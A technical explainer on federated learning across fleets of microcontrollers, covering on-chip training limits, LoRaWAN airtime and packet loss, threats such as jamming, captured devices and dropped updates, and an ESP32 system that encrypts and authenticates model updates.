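# Federated learning on microcontrollers: securing the radio link and resisting malicious updates

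## How a fleet of microcontrollers trains a shared model, and who can attack it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on many devices without gathering their data in one place. Each device trains a copy of the model on the data it has recorded and sends only the changed weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to a server, which merges the copies. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published the standard algorithm for mobile phones in 2017. Since 2021 researchers have been adapting the method to microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside sensors, wearables and irrigation controllers.

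Moving federated learning to microcontrollers makes it harder to secure. A microcontroller often sits on a pole or in a field where anyone can pick it up, usually reports by radio, and has little memory or energy to spare for cryptography. Federated learning also has a weakness unrelated to radio. The server merges updates it cannot check directly, because the data behind them never leave the devices.

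### Why training strains the chip

A microcontroller combines a processor, working memory (RAM) and permanent storage (flash) on one chip. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) gives typical figures of about 128 KB of RAM, 1 MB of flash, a clock of 20 to 200 MHz and a power draw in milliwatts or less. The ESP32, a cheap chip with built-in Wi-Fi that many experiments use, is at the upper end with 520 KB of RAM and a 240 MHz clock. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 70 works on learning in such devices, some running in 8 KB at roughly 1 mW and others on chips that draw several hundred milliwatts.

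The same survey sets its upper limit at 500 MHz and 500 mW, which excludes work on the Raspberry Pi unless it was explicitly designed for microcontroller limits. This is sensible because a defence that runs comfortably on a Pi may not fit on a microcontroller. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares a Raspberry Pi 5, which has 8 GB of memory and a 2.4 GHz clock, with a typical STM32 development board, which has 640 KB and 120 MHz. The Pi's clock is 20 times faster and its memory is more than 12,000 times larger.

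Running a trained model takes fairly little memory because the chip works through the network layer by layer and can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it. Training adds a backward pass, backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. The chip has to keep the intermediate outputs (activations) from the first pass for this calculation. It also needs room for a gradient, meaning the direction and size of the correction, for every weight it changes, and many training methods also store a running average of past gradients. The chip cannot easily move these values to flash because they change constantly. Pavan and colleagues therefore treat peak RAM, the most memory in use at any one moment, as the constraint that determines whether training is possible.

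*TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reproduces measurements by Ji Lin and colleagues of the memory needed to train a small image-recognition network. Full backpropagation peaked at 2,939 KB, many times what a typical microcontroller has. Lin's group reduced the peak to 141 KB with no loss of accuracy. Updating only the weights that contribute most to accuracy brought it down to 335 KB. The rest of the saving came from planning the backward pass at compile time and reordering its operations so that fewer values are in memory at once. Time per image fell from 8.5 seconds to 0.37.

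Training is also difficult because microcontroller models usually store weights as 8-bit integers. On a car-recognition dataset, accuracy dropped from 56.7% to 31.2% with naive training in that format. Rescaling the gradients to match the integer weights restored it to 55.2% without using more memory.

Off-the-shelf software offers little help with training on microcontrollers. *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026) notes that neither of the two official machine-learning libraries for the ESP32-S3 supports training, and its implementation uses hand-written code for every layer and gradient.

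### One round of training

Federated training proceeds in rounds. Raghuwanshi and colleagues describe the usual sequence:

1. The server sends the current global model to the devices.
2. Each device trains that model on its own data, often for several passes (epochs).
3. Each device sends its update to the server, either as the full set of new weights or as the difference from the global model.
4. The server combines the updates into a new global model.
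5. The server sends the new model out, and the next round begins.

The rounds continue until the model's error is low enough or the energy budget runs out. A gateway may stand between the devices and the server, but it only relays radio traffic.

For step 4 almost everyone starts from federated averaging, or FedAvg, the algorithm of McMahan's group. It is a weighted mean:

**w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ**

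Here wₖ is the set of weights that device k returns, nₖ is the number of training samples it used, and n is the total number of samples across all participating devices. Suppose one device trained on 300 samples and returns 0.20 for one weight, while another trained on 100 samples and returns 0.60. The new value is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.30.

The server cannot see the data, so it has to accept the weights and sample count that each device reports. If the second device in the example falsely reports 900 samples, the average moves to 0.50. The formula also does not limit the size of an update, so one of seven devices with equal sample counts can shift the average by any amount by sending a deviation seven times as large.

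Updates from honest devices also differ. In *On-Device Federated Learning for Energy-Efficient Smart Irrigation* (2025), each of seven boards held records from a single soil type and learned when that soil needs water. Data that differ in this way from device to device are called non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed". Sensor data are normally non-IID, since no two sensors stand in the same spot. This slows learning, because updates that would change the model in opposite ways partly cancel out when averaged. It also complicates defence, because an update very different from the others may come from an attacker or from the only board in sandy soil.

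### What has run on real chips

*TinyFedTL* (Kopparapu and Lin, 2021) was the first well-known attempt at federated learning on microcontrollers. It put an image network of 221,794 weights on an Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense and, to fit within the board's memory, trained only the last layer, which has 514 weights. The program still took up 210 KB of the board's 256 KB of RAM. Twenty training passes on an image took 214 milliseconds, but sending the 514 weights between the board and a laptop over a serial cable took more than 30 seconds each way, partly because the encoding used some 6,000 bytes for numbers that fit in about 2,000.

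*TinyFedTL* tested a single Arduino connected by a cable. Its learning curves for several devices came from a simulation that ran the same C++ code but used a larger network, which did not fit on the Arduino. The network that did fit produced poor features, with only 16 of its 256 outputs ever nonzero. The paper is good evidence about memory and timing, but very little evidence that a group of Arduinos can learn together.

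The irrigation system went further by training every layer of its network on its clients, seven STM32F722ZE microcontrollers (216 MHz, 256 KB of RAM), each with a separate Wi-Fi module. The network had about 3,600 weights (14.6 KB), and training used less than 50 KB of RAM. After three rounds of 50 epochs each, the boards reached 70–82% accuracy on their own soil types, compared with 80–85% for PCs doing the same job. The data came from a public collection of crop records, not from sensors in a field.

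*On-Device Federated Learning for Energy-Efficient Smart Irrigation* also reports some numbers that should be treated with caution. It gives the global model's accuracy as more than 90% after the third round, but defines that figure as the average of the clients' test results, none of which exceeds 82%. It puts training at about 70 millijoules per epoch and a single prediction at 0.95 millijoules. The energy reported for an epoch is therefore enough for only about 74 predictions, but an epoch should cover several hundred samples, each of which needs a prediction and a backward pass. Training probably uses much more energy than reported. The energy figures also leave out the radio.

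In *Um Framework para Realizar Aprendizado Federado em Ambientes com Recursos de Hardware*, Tomich and Maia trained a shared model on three ESP32 boards over Wi-Fi. The network had 39 weights and biases and sorted iris flowers into three species, with 40 flowers per board. Accuracy rose from 76% to 92% over 12 rounds. This is a toy task, but the power measurements are useful. A board drew 340 mW when idle and 410 mW when training. Idling alone uses roughly 8 watt-hours a day, which is far too much for long battery life, and training adds only a fifth. On hardware like this, sleep time therefore matters more for battery life than training efficiency.

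*RockNet* (2025), the largest of these experiments, pools the devices' memory instead of averaging finished models. It spreads the training of one time-series classifier over a wireless testbed of 20 ultra-low-power devices. Training on a single device would have exceeded its RAM by 428%, but with 20 sharing the work, each used 37.2% of its RAM. Training took up to 86 times longer and used up to 57 times more energy than a simpler neural network needs on one device.

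| System | Hardware | Real devices | Weights trained | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kopparapu and Lin | Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense | 1 | 514 | Serial cable |
| Smart irrigation | STM32F722ZE | 7 | about 3,600 | Wi-Fi |
| Tomich and Maia | ESP32 | 3 | 39 | Wi-Fi |

Real fleets exist, but they and their models are small. Their Wi-Fi links also make the results look better than they would over long-range, low-power radio, which carries far less data. Many other proposals are never tested on a microcontroller. *Reliable Federated TinyML Deployment for IoT Security* (2026), for instance, lists an end-to-end test on a microcontroller such as the ESP32 as future work.

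### Five attackers

An attacker can damage four properties of the system. Confidentiality means outsiders cannot read the updates or the model. Integrity means the global model is the one honest training would have produced. Availability means training rounds finish. Privacy concerns the people or places behind the data, and it can fail even when nobody has stolen a record, because an update carries traces of the data used to compute it.

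**A passive listener** receives and records but never transmits. Near an unencrypted radio link, a cheap receiver is enough. Sometimes the listener need not even be near. The irrigation boards exchanged their models through a public message broker, a relay on the internet that forwards messages to anyone who subscribes to a topic, over a channel with neither encryption nor authentication. Anyone who knew the topic name could have collected every update. (The article later describes encryption and a broker login as part of the system, but the connection settings it lists are the unencrypted ones.)

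**An active radio attacker** also transmits, and can forge an update, alter one in transit, replay an old one or jam the channel. Jamming is the crudest of these attacks and the hardest to prevent, because cryptography can't make a blocked message arrive. The harm depends on how the server handles missing updates. Tomich and Maia's server waits until every registered board has sent its model, so an attacker who blocks one board out of three stops the training.

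**An attacker who has captured one device** has access to its memory, stored data and secret keys. The attacker can impersonate any device in the fleet if they all share one key, but only the captured device if each has its own. Even then, plain averaging gives that one device considerable influence over the shared model.

Huckelberry and colleagues scored attacks on small devices with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry scale from 0 to 10. Eavesdropping got 6.5, while interception and tampering with model updates sent to a device each got 7.5. Physical attacks scored lower, between 4.2 and 6.1. These physical-attack scores are probably too low for a federated fleet. They are based on the assumption that damage stays within the attacked device, but in a fleet a captured device's output goes into the model that all the others use.

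**An attacker who controls many devices** may have spread malware through the fleet or registered false identities (a Sybil attack). Controlling many devices gives the attacker more weight in the average. It also weakens defences that look for outliers, because they assume that most updates are honest, and a coordinated group can make its own updates look ordinary. The group can distort the model by corrupting either the training data or the updates themselves.

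Encrypting the radio link does not stop **a dishonest server**, because the server is one end of that link. Its operator may follow the protocol but study each update for the information it reveals. A worse operator could also change the global model or send different models to different devices. This threat matters little when one company runs both the sensors and the server, and more when farms or patients lend their devices to someone else's project.

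| Attacker | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive listener | Yes, without encryption | No | No | Yes, without encryption |
| Active radio attacker | Yes, without encryption | Yes, without authentication | Yes, by jamming | Yes, without encryption |
| Holder of one captured device | Yes, for the global model | Yes | Only if the server waits for every device | Yes, for that device's data |
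| Controller of many devices | Yes, for the global model | Yes, the main danger | Yes, by withholding updates | Yes, for those devices' data |
| Dishonest server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the main danger |

### A genuine sender can send a false update

The usual way to keep strangers out is to give each device a secret key. The device uses the key and the message to compute a short value, called a message authentication code or tag, and attaches it to the message. The server computes the tag again and compares the two. A match proves that a key holder produced the message and that nobody altered it on the way. If the message also contains a counter or round number, the server can reject replayed messages.

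None of this shows that the update came from correct training on accurate readings. Suppose someone waters the ground around one moisture sensor every evening for a month. The board trains correctly on the misleading readings and sends the update with a valid tag, so the server accepts it. Someone could also replace the board's software with a program that skips training and makes up the weights. That program can still use the stored key, so its tag is valid too.

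Encryption and authentication tags therefore protect against outsiders, except jammers, but not against anyone who controls a device in the fleet. To defend against such an insider, the server can examine the updates, though this is difficult when non-IID data make honest updates differ widely. It can also require evidence that the device ran the right program, which would expose the replaced software but not the watered sensor.

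## Sending updates over LoRaWAN

Most fleets that have trained on real chips used Wi-Fi, which rarely reaches a distant field or bridge. Sensors in such places often use LoRa, a radio technique that covers kilometres on battery power by sending very slowly. LoRaWAN is the network protocol that runs on top of LoRa, and its gateways relay data between the devices and the server. *Federated Learning Over LoRa Networks* (Singh and Borkotoky, 2025) gives LoRaWAN's data rates as 300 to 27,000 bits per second.

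LoRaWAN suits sensors that occasionally report a few bytes, but federated learning moves thousands of bytes in both directions every round. In Class A, LoRaWAN's lowest-power mode, a device listens only briefly after each of its own transmissions, so it must transmit at least ten times to receive a global model that fills ten packets. Class B adds scheduled listening times and Class C listens continuously, and both use more energy.

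*CE-FedAvg* (Razaghi and Aral, 2026) adapts federated averaging by rearranging the exchange between server and devices to stay within standard LoRaWAN operation. It shrinks each message by sparsification (sending only some of the weights), quantisation (sending each with fewer bits) and light compression. Every device generates the same random starting model from a short shared number, the seed, so the server never has to send one. Razaghi and Aral ran the system on "heterogeneous edge devices" and a low-power gateway. Those devices could include Raspberry Pis, so the work is better evidence that training can follow LoRaWAN's rules than that it fits in a microcontroller's memory.

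### What an update costs in airtime

In *Model CBOR Serialization for Federated Learning*, Zandberg, Gulati and colleagues (2024) calculated message sizes for TinyFL, their message format for fleets of microcontrollers. With 1,000 weights stored as 2-byte half-precision numbers, the server's global-model message takes 2,027 bytes and a device's update takes 2,032. With 8-byte numbers, the update grows to 9,050 bytes. JSON, the text format common on the web, needs 4,052 bytes even in its best case, where every weight is exactly 1.0.

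A LoRaWAN packet cannot hold 2,032 bytes. The limit depends on the spreading factor (SF), a setting from 7 to 12 that trades speed for range. The LoRa Alliance's *RP002-1.0.5 LoRaWAN Regional Parameters* (2025) allows 222 bytes of application data at SF7, the fastest common European setting, and 51 bytes at SF12, the slowest. The SF7 limit rises to 242 bytes if the network has no repeaters. A European device should also keep to a 1% duty cycle, which means transmitting no more than 1% of the time (The Things Network).

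The airtime formula comes from Semtech's *SX1272/3/6/7/8 LoRa Modem Design Guide* (2013); Semtech makes the LoRa chips. LoRa sends data as symbols, each lasting 2^SF / bandwidth seconds. With the usual header and checksum, the number of symbols after the preamble is:

**N = 8 + ⌈(8·PL − 4·SF + 44) / (4·(SF − 2·DE))⌉ × (CR + 4)**

PL is the packet length in bytes, including the 13 bytes that LoRaWAN adds. DE is 1 at SF11 and SF12 and 0 otherwise. CR is 1 at LoRaWAN's usual level of error correction. The preamble adds 12.25 symbols. For a full packet at SF7, PL is 235 and the fraction is 67.7, which rounds up to 68, so N is 8 + 68 × 5 = 348.

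| Step (125 kHz bandwidth) | SF7 | SF12 |
|---|---|---|
| Packets for 2,032 bytes | 10 | 40 |
| Length of a full packet | 235 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Duration of one symbol | 1.024 ms | 32.768 ms |
| Symbols per full packet, with preamble | 360.25 | 85.25 |
| Airtime of a full packet | 0.369 s | 2.79 s |
| Airtime of the update (last packet shorter) | 3.41 s | 111.6 s |
| Elapsed time at 1% duty cycle | 5.7 minutes | 3.1 hours |

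The formula agrees well with a hardware measurement. *The Effects of Weight Quantization on Online Federated Learning for the IoT* (Llisterri Giménez, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 222-byte LoRa packet took 1.520 seconds to send at SF9. The formula gives 1.517 seconds with the stronger error correction that their software library uses by default.

A model with a thousand weights is small. The irrigation network has about 3,600. At the original 4 bytes per weight, one device would take about 40 minutes at SF7, or 22 hours at SF12, to upload its weights for one round.

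At least two published training times for LoRa are wrong when checked against this formula. In *Federated Learning framework for LoRaWAN-enabled IIoT communication*, Torres Sanchez, Borges and colleagues (2024) trained a fault detector for construction machines with 357 weights (1.39 KB), simulating four devices on a laptop. The detector reached 92.3% accuracy, and they estimated that sending the messages for 80 rounds at SF7 would take 52.8 minutes. That estimate assumes one message every 6.2 seconds, which is the legal interval for a 10-byte payload. Full packets must be sent 37 seconds apart, which raises the total to about 5.3 hours. Llisterri Giménez and colleagues overestimate the time instead. They give 100 hours to send a model of 16,379 weights at full precision, but their own packet measurements imply about 12.5 hours. This eightfold error may come from confusing bits with bytes.

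Torres Sanchez and colleagues also found that the easiest way to reduce upload time is to communicate less often. For the same total amount of training, 4 rounds of 20 epochs gave 92.9% accuracy, slightly better than the average for 80 rounds of one epoch. Uploading the updates for four rounds takes about 16 minutes. Merging the models only once, after 80 epochs, gave the worst results.

### Shrinking the update

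Llisterri Giménez and colleagues tested quantisation on three Arduino Portenta H7 boards, which are fast for microcontrollers (480 MHz, 1 MB of RAM). The boards learned to recognise four spoken words. To send its weights, each board found the smallest and largest, divided the range between them into equal steps and sent each weight as a step number. With 8 bits per weight and weights between −0.5 and 0.5, the error in each weight is at most about 0.002. The server needs the smallest and largest weights to convert the step numbers back.

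Seven bits per weight worked as well as 32, with accuracy between 95% and 98%, and cut traffic by a factor of 4.6. Accuracy was 74% with five bits, and the model learned nothing with three. The updates went to a PC by serial cable, so packet loss did not affect these results.

Bandaru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning for Remote IoT over LPWAN*, compressed much harder, in a simulation of seven sensor sites on a bridge. Their image network, InceptionV3, is far too big for a microcontroller, but they trained only its last layers, and the steps apply to any model:

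1. The full update was about 8,420 kB.
2. Keeping only the largest 0.1% of the changes left 2,106 numbers, or 16.8 kB.
3. Cutting each number from 32 bits to 8 left 10.6 kB.
4. A standard lossless compressor, zlib, brought it to about 5 kB.

The third step saves less than the expected factor of four because each number is sent with its position in the model, and the positions do not shrink. With perfect radio links, compression lowered accuracy from about 90% to 85%. Realistic packet loss lowered it further, to about 83%.

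Even at 5 kB, each device transmitted for 6.6 minutes a round with the best of three methods for choosing the spreading factor. With this method, the system took 5.2 hours to reach 80% accuracy, counting only transmission time. A 1% duty cycle on both the server and the devices would extend that to about three weeks.

### When a packet goes missing

Triantafyllou, Siniosoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Resource efficient federated LoRaWAN architecture for far-edge IoT applications*, report that more than 90% of packets arrive when a small model trains over their LoRaWAN system for farms. That rate is fine for sensor readings but poor for an update split across ten packets. At 90% delivery, if losses are independent, all ten packets arrive only 35% of the time, and all forty packets of the SF12 version arrive 1.5% of the time.

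Erasure coding solves most of this. The sender turns k packets into a larger number n, each a mixture of the originals, and the receiver can rebuild the update from any k of them. Sending 14 coded packets instead of the 10 originals gets the update through 99% of the time at the same loss rate, but uses 40% more airtime.

Singh and Borkotoky simulated 20 devices learning to read handwritten digits within 500 metres of a server, with a 1% duty cycle. Without erasure coding, training failed almost completely. Devices rarely received the whole global model, so after the first round they had almost nothing to send. Doubling the number of packets fixed it, and by round 15 the extra time was only 49%, where one might expect 100%. As training settles, more weights fall to zero and the messages compress better. (Encryption does not hide a message's length, so a listener could probably follow the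 progress of training from this shrinkage alone.)

Both simulations leave out Class A. The boards could instead relay messages to one another over plain LoRa, without LoRaWAN. In *Demo*, Llisterri Giménez, Freitag and colleagues built such a mesh from real microcontrollers, pairing each Portenta board with an ESP32-based radio board. They argue that LoRaWAN lacks the downlink capacity for federated learning. But such a mesh also loses LoRaWAN's keys and tags, which the designer has to replace.

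### What LoRaWAN already protects

In LoRaWAN 1.0, a device and the network share a secret 128-bit root key. To join, the device sends its identity, a number called a nonce, and a tag computed with the root key. The network checks the tag and returns its own nonce, encrypted. Both sides then use AES-128, a standard cipher, to derive the same two session keys from the root key and the nonces, so the session keys are never sent over the air.

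The application session key encrypts the payload. The network session key produces a 4-byte tag that covers the header, the encrypted payload and a frame counter. The counter rises with every packet so that the receiver can reject replays. Four bytes is short for a tag, but an attacker guessing tags with full-size packets at SF7 would need about 50 years of continuous transmission on one channel to expect one success.

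Gateways hold no keys. The network server checks the tag and passes the payload, still encrypted, to the application server, which decrypts it. The weak point is between these two servers, because nothing in LoRaWAN protects the payload from alteration once the tag has been checked. LoRaWAN uses AES in a mode that combines the message with a stream of pseudo-random bits, so an attacker who flips a bit of the encrypted payload flips the same bit of the message. Flipping the top exponent bit of a half-precision weight of 0.20 turns it into about 13,100, and plain averaging does not limit the size of a weight. In a quantised update, altering just one of the two end points rescales every weight. Operators usually encrypt the internet connection between the servers, but this does not protect against whoever runs the network server.

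Several other weaknesses depend on the version:

| Weakness | Versions | Consequence for training |
|---|---|---|
| Devices with factory-set session keys may restart the frame counter at zero after a reboot | 1.0 to 1.0.3 | Old fragments become valid again, and two messages may share one pseudo-random stream |
| Devices choose join nonces at random, and the server may forget old ones | 1.0 to 1.0.3 | A replayed join request can disrupt a device's session |
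| An acknowledgement does not identify the packet it confirms | All 1.0 versions | An attacker can hold one back and use it to "confirm" a lost fragment |
| The root key and a recorded join are enough to recompute session keys | 1.0 and 1.1 | Whoever extracts the key from a captured device can decrypt earlier recordings |
| No tag protects the payload beyond the network server | 1.0 and 1.1 | Weights can change between servers |

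LoRaWAN 1.0.4 (2020) requires devices to keep their counters through a reboot and replaces random join nonces with ones that increase with each join. Version 1.1 (2017) uses separate root keys for the network and the application and ties each acknowledgement to the packet it confirms. However, a 1.1 device falls back to the 1.0 rules when it joins a 1.0 network, so the protections depend on the network's version as well as the device's.

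### One extra tag or many

A device can close the gap between the servers by adding a tag of its own, typically 16 bytes, under a key that only it and the training server hold. (A handshake above the radio layer can set up that key.) The device can tag every packet or the update as a whole. By the airtime formula, the 2,032-byte update then costs:

| Extra protection | SF7 packets | SF7 time at 1% | SF12 packets | SF12 time at 1% |
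|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5.7 min | 40 | 3.1 h |
| One tag per update | 10 | 5.7 min | 41 | 3.1 h |
| One tag per packet | 10 | 6.1 min | 59 | 4.6 h |

Putting a tag on every packet makes little difference at SF7, but at SF12 the tag takes 16 of the 51 available bytes and makes the upload 47% longer.

The server can check the single tag only once it has the complete update, so one missing fragment leaves the rest unverifiable. If a fragment has been altered, the server must discard the whole update because it cannot tell which fragment is at fault. Erasure coding recovers missing fragments but makes alteration worse, because one altered fragment can spread errors through the whole reconstruction. With a tag on each packet, the server would drop the altered one and rebuild the update from the others.

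For most fleets, the single tag still looks like the better choice at slow settings. LoRaWAN's own 4-byte tag already lets the network reject packets damaged or forged on the radio link, so the extra tag only has to catch tampering beyond that link, which should be rare. A fleet owner who distrusts the network operator could compromise by sending one tag for every five or ten packets.

### Jamming and battery draining

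A LoRaWAN header contains the device's address unencrypted, so a jammer with an ordinary LoRa radio can read it and jam only a particular device's packets. At SF7, the address has arrived about 31 ms into a 369 ms packet. At SF12, it has arrived 0.83 seconds into a 2.79-second packet, which leaves almost two seconds for jamming.

If an update is split into ten packets without erasure coding, a jammer can make the update unusable by blocking any one of them. If the update is encoded as 14 packets, any 10 of which are enough to recover it, the jammer has to block five. Adding gateways also helps, because only one gateway needs to receive each packet, and a jammer close to one gateway may be too weak to block reception at another.

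Raising the spreading factor slows transmission. This is a reasonable response to accidental collisions, but it helps a deliberate jammer because longer packets are easier targets. Singh and Borkotoky simulated heavy interference from ordinary devices, each sending about ten packets an hour. With roughly 80 such devices inside the 500-metre circle, SF9 and SF10 performed about equally, while with roughly 800, SF10 did much better.

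Jamming can also run down a battery. If a device asks for acknowledgements, an attacker can block either the packet or the reply, and the device sends the packet again. Early LoRaWAN 1.0 specifications suggest up to eight attempts. Llisterri Giménez and colleagues measured a LoRa board drawing 194 mA at 5 volts while sending, or about 1.5 joules per 222-byte packet at SF9. Sending their speech model once, at 7 bits per weight, takes 65 packets and about 96 joules. With eight attempts at every packet, it takes about 770 joules. Two AA cells hold around 25,000 joules, enough for about 260 normal uploads but only 33 under attack.

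The duty cycle limits how fast the attacker can drain the battery. A device that obeys the 1% rule transmits for at most 864 seconds a day, which uses about 840 joules on this board, so the attacker needs about a month to empty the two cells. That is still a serious failure for a sensor meant to last for years. A safer design sends fragments without requesting acknowledgements, includes some spare coded packets, and lets the server request anything missing in a single reply. The firmware should also cap the energy it uses per round and skip the rest of the round once it reaches the cap.

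### Silencing selected devices

An attacker may do more harm by blocking only a few devices. Federated averaging divides by the number of samples held by the devices whose updates arrive, so the average leaves out a blocked device's update. In the earlier two-device example, blocking the second device lowers the average from 0.30 to 0.20, even though every message the server accepts is genuine.

Bandaru and colleagues produced this effect by accident. Each of their seven devices held only one kind of sensor signal, and one of their methods chose the spreading factor to suit the device with the most data. That setting was often too fast for more distant devices. Accuracy levelled off at about 68%, compared with 83% when the choice took all the devices into account.

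*Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) studied an attacker who deliberately drops updates, using image and text datasets but no radios or microcontrollers. The attacker wants the model to fail on one class of inputs. It cannot read the encrypted updates, but it can see which devices participate, and it receives the global model every round because it takes part as an ordinary device. After each round it measures how much the model improved on the target class and credits that improvement to every device that took part. Over many rounds, the devices that matter most to that class get the highest average credit, and the attacker begins to drop their updates.

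In a text-classification task, dropping five devices that held the target class cut accuracy on that class from 87% to 17%. Adding malicious updates from the same number of devices cut it to 0%. In an image task, an attacker who could watch only a third of the devices caused a 43% relative drop in accuracy.

The attacker needs time to find the right devices. With 100 devices and 10 taking part in each round, Severi and colleagues estimate that the attacker needs about 46 rounds to see them all. At the upload times worked out above, that takes more than four hours at SF7 and about six days at SF12. In a sensor fleet, an attacker who already knows which board stands in sandy soil may be able to skip this step, because the address in each packet's header shows which packets to jam.

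Severi and colleagues' defence runs on the server and needs no extra code on the devices. The server makes the same estimate of which devices contribute most to the threatened class and invites them more often, so enough useful updates arrive despite the blocking. Accuracy on the target class rose to 96%, higher than before the attack. It reached 94% against dropping and malicious updates together when the server also limited the size of each update.

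The defence depends on several devices holding similar data. In a fleet like the seven irrigation boards, where each board covers a different soil type, no other board can replace one that has been silenced. The server can still record how often each device sends updates and hold back a new global model when a device has been missing for several rounds. An attacker could use this to stall training, but a stalled model is usually safer than one that has stopped learning about sandy soil without anyone noticing.

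## An ESP32 system that encrypts and authenticates its updates

An extra tag can close the gaps that LoRaWAN leaves, but only if the device and the training server share a key that nobody else has. *Secure Federated Intrusion Detection for Resource-Constrained IoT Devices Using Lightweight Cryptography* (Tursynbek, Albanbay and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets up such keys and uses them in every round. Three ESP32-S3 boards trained an intrusion detector, a model that classifies network traffic as normal or as a type of attack. The boards sent encrypted updates over Wi-Fi to the server, a Raspberry Pi 4.

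The boards are powerful for microcontrollers. Each has a 240 MHz dual-core processor, 512 KB of on-chip RAM and 8 MB of external RAM, which the training firmware uses. The network has about 46 inputs, hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, and 16 outputs, which makes roughly 9,800 weights, or 39 KB. The training method, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, so the weights, gradients and averages together take about 156 KB. Activations need additional memory, so a chip with 256 KB of RAM would struggle to train this network.

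The team took 5,000 records from CICIoT2023, a public collection of traffic from 105 devices. They kept 1,000 for testing and split the other 4,000 evenly among the boards, giving each a similar mix of traffic. Similar mixes are easier to train on than the non-IID data of a real fleet. After 20 rounds of one epoch each, the shared model reached 85.43% accuracy, compared with 86.80% for a model trained on all the data in one place.

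Encryption cannot explain that gap, because decryption returns exactly the weights that the board encrypted. The gap could be due to chance, since a test on 1,000 records has a sampling error of about one percentage point. Accuracy in a single test of that size is always a whole number of tenths of a percent, so 85.43% may be an average of several runs. The more useful result is that an ESP32 can train, encrypt and transmit in one program.

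### Agreeing on session keys

Before the first round, each board runs a handshake with the server using elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman (ECDH), which lets two parties create a shared secret over a channel that others can hear. Each side picks a secret random number and computes a public key from it. Each then combines its own secret number with the other's public key, and both get the same result. A listener who has only the two public keys cannot feasibly compute that result.

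ECDH alone does not prove who is at the other end. An attacker in the middle could run one exchange with the board and another with the server, and read everything that passes. The handshake therefore also relies on a master key that both sides already hold:

1. The board computes its device key as HMAC(master key, device identity). HMAC is a standard way of computing a tag from a key and a message.
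2. The board creates a random value and a new ECDH key pair. It sends its identity, the random value and its public key, with a tag computed under the device key.
3. The server computes the same device key from the master key and the identity it received, and checks the tag.
4. The server sends back its own random value and public key, with a tag covering the exchange so far.
5. Both sides compute the ECDH secret. They feed it, along with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the messages exchanged, into a function that produces the session keys, one for encryption and one for tags.
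6. Each side sends a final tag to show that it has derived the same keys.

If an attacker changes a byte on the way, the two sides have different hashes and the final tags do not match.

Each handshake uses new ECDH key pairs, so someone who records the traffic and later steals the master key still cannot decrypt the recording. LoRaWAN lacks this protection. Tursynbek and colleagues recommend a new handshake after a restart, a timeout or a set number of rounds.

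### What each message contains

After the handshake, the board sends five fields in each round:

| Field | Attack it helps to stop |
|---|---|
| Device identity | Passing one device's update off as another's |
| Round number | Submitting an old update in a later round |
| Nonce (a random value, new for each message) | Comparing two messages encrypted with the same pseudo-random stream |
| Ciphertext (the encrypted update) | Reading the weights |
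| 32-byte tag over the other four fields | Altering or forging any of them |

The nonce must not repeat under the same key, because the system encrypts in counter mode and computes each pseudo-random stream from the key and the nonce. If a board used the same stream twice, an attacker could combine the two ciphertexts to cancel out the stream and learn how the updates differ. As in LoRaWAN, counter mode also lets an attacker flip chosen bits of a weight, but here the tag exposes the change.

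The server first checks that the round number is current and that it has not already accepted this message. It then recomputes the tag and discards the message if the result differs from the tag it received. If the tags match, the server decrypts the update and passes it to federated averaging. This order keeps forged data out of the decryption and unpacking code, where it could trigger a harmful bug.

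The server must mark a round or nonce as used only after the tag check has passed. Otherwise an attacker could send junk data under a board's identity, and the server would reject the board's real update as a duplicate.

An attacker could record an update in round 3 and send it again in round 15. The old weights would pull the model back towards an earlier state, but the server rejects them because the message carries the number 3. Changing the number to 15 makes the tag invalid. The round number also protects against an attacker who jams the original transmission while recording it. The server has then never received the message, so the nonce is new and the tag is valid, and the server can tell that the message is old only from its round number.

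### What encryption costs

Tursynbek and colleagues tested three lightweight ciphers, which are designed for small devices. SPECK was the fastest at 0.135 microseconds per byte, followed by SIMON at 0.407 and PRESENT at 89.4. PRESENT took about 660 times as long per byte as SPECK but reportedly used only about three times as much energy (446.2 millijoules against 138.3).

The energy figures cover entire benchmark runs, and the runs processed very different amounts of data. The team calculated energy as:

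**E = (P_active − P_idle) × t**

SPECK encrypted 1,250,000 blocks of 8 bytes, or 10 MB, which takes 1.35 seconds at its measured speed. During encryption the board drew about 0.105 watts more than when idle, which works out to 142 millijoules, close to the reported figure. PRESENT encrypted only 5,000 blocks, or 40 kB, but the same calculation gives 429 millijoules, about 800 times as much energy per byte as SPECK.

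| | SPECK | SIMON | PRESENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAM | 504 bytes | 568 bytes | 656 bytes |
| Reported energy | 138.3 mJ | 184.9 mJ | 446.2 mJ |
| Data encrypted in the benchmark | 10 MB | 4 MB | 40 kB |
| Energy per byte | 14 nJ | 46 nJ | 11,200 nJ |
| Time for a 39 KB update | 5.3 ms | 16 ms | 3.5 s |
| Energy for a 39 KB update | 0.5 mJ | 1.8 mJ | 436 mJ |

These figures leave out the board's idle power, the tags, the handshake and the radio.

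PRESENT's designers intended it for hardware. It repeatedly rearranges the 64 bits of each block, which needs only wires in a circuit but many instructions in software. Even allowing for this, the measured speed works out at about 170,000 clock cycles per 8-byte block, which suggests that the code was far from optimised.

The flash figures also look too high. Each cipher appears to need 30 to 31 KB, even after the team subtracted the size of a minimal program. In *The Cost of OSCORE and EDHOC for Constrained Devices*, Hristozov, Huber and colleagues (2021) fitted both AES encryption and HMAC into about 3.5 KB. Most of the 30 KB is probably supporting code that all three tests shared.

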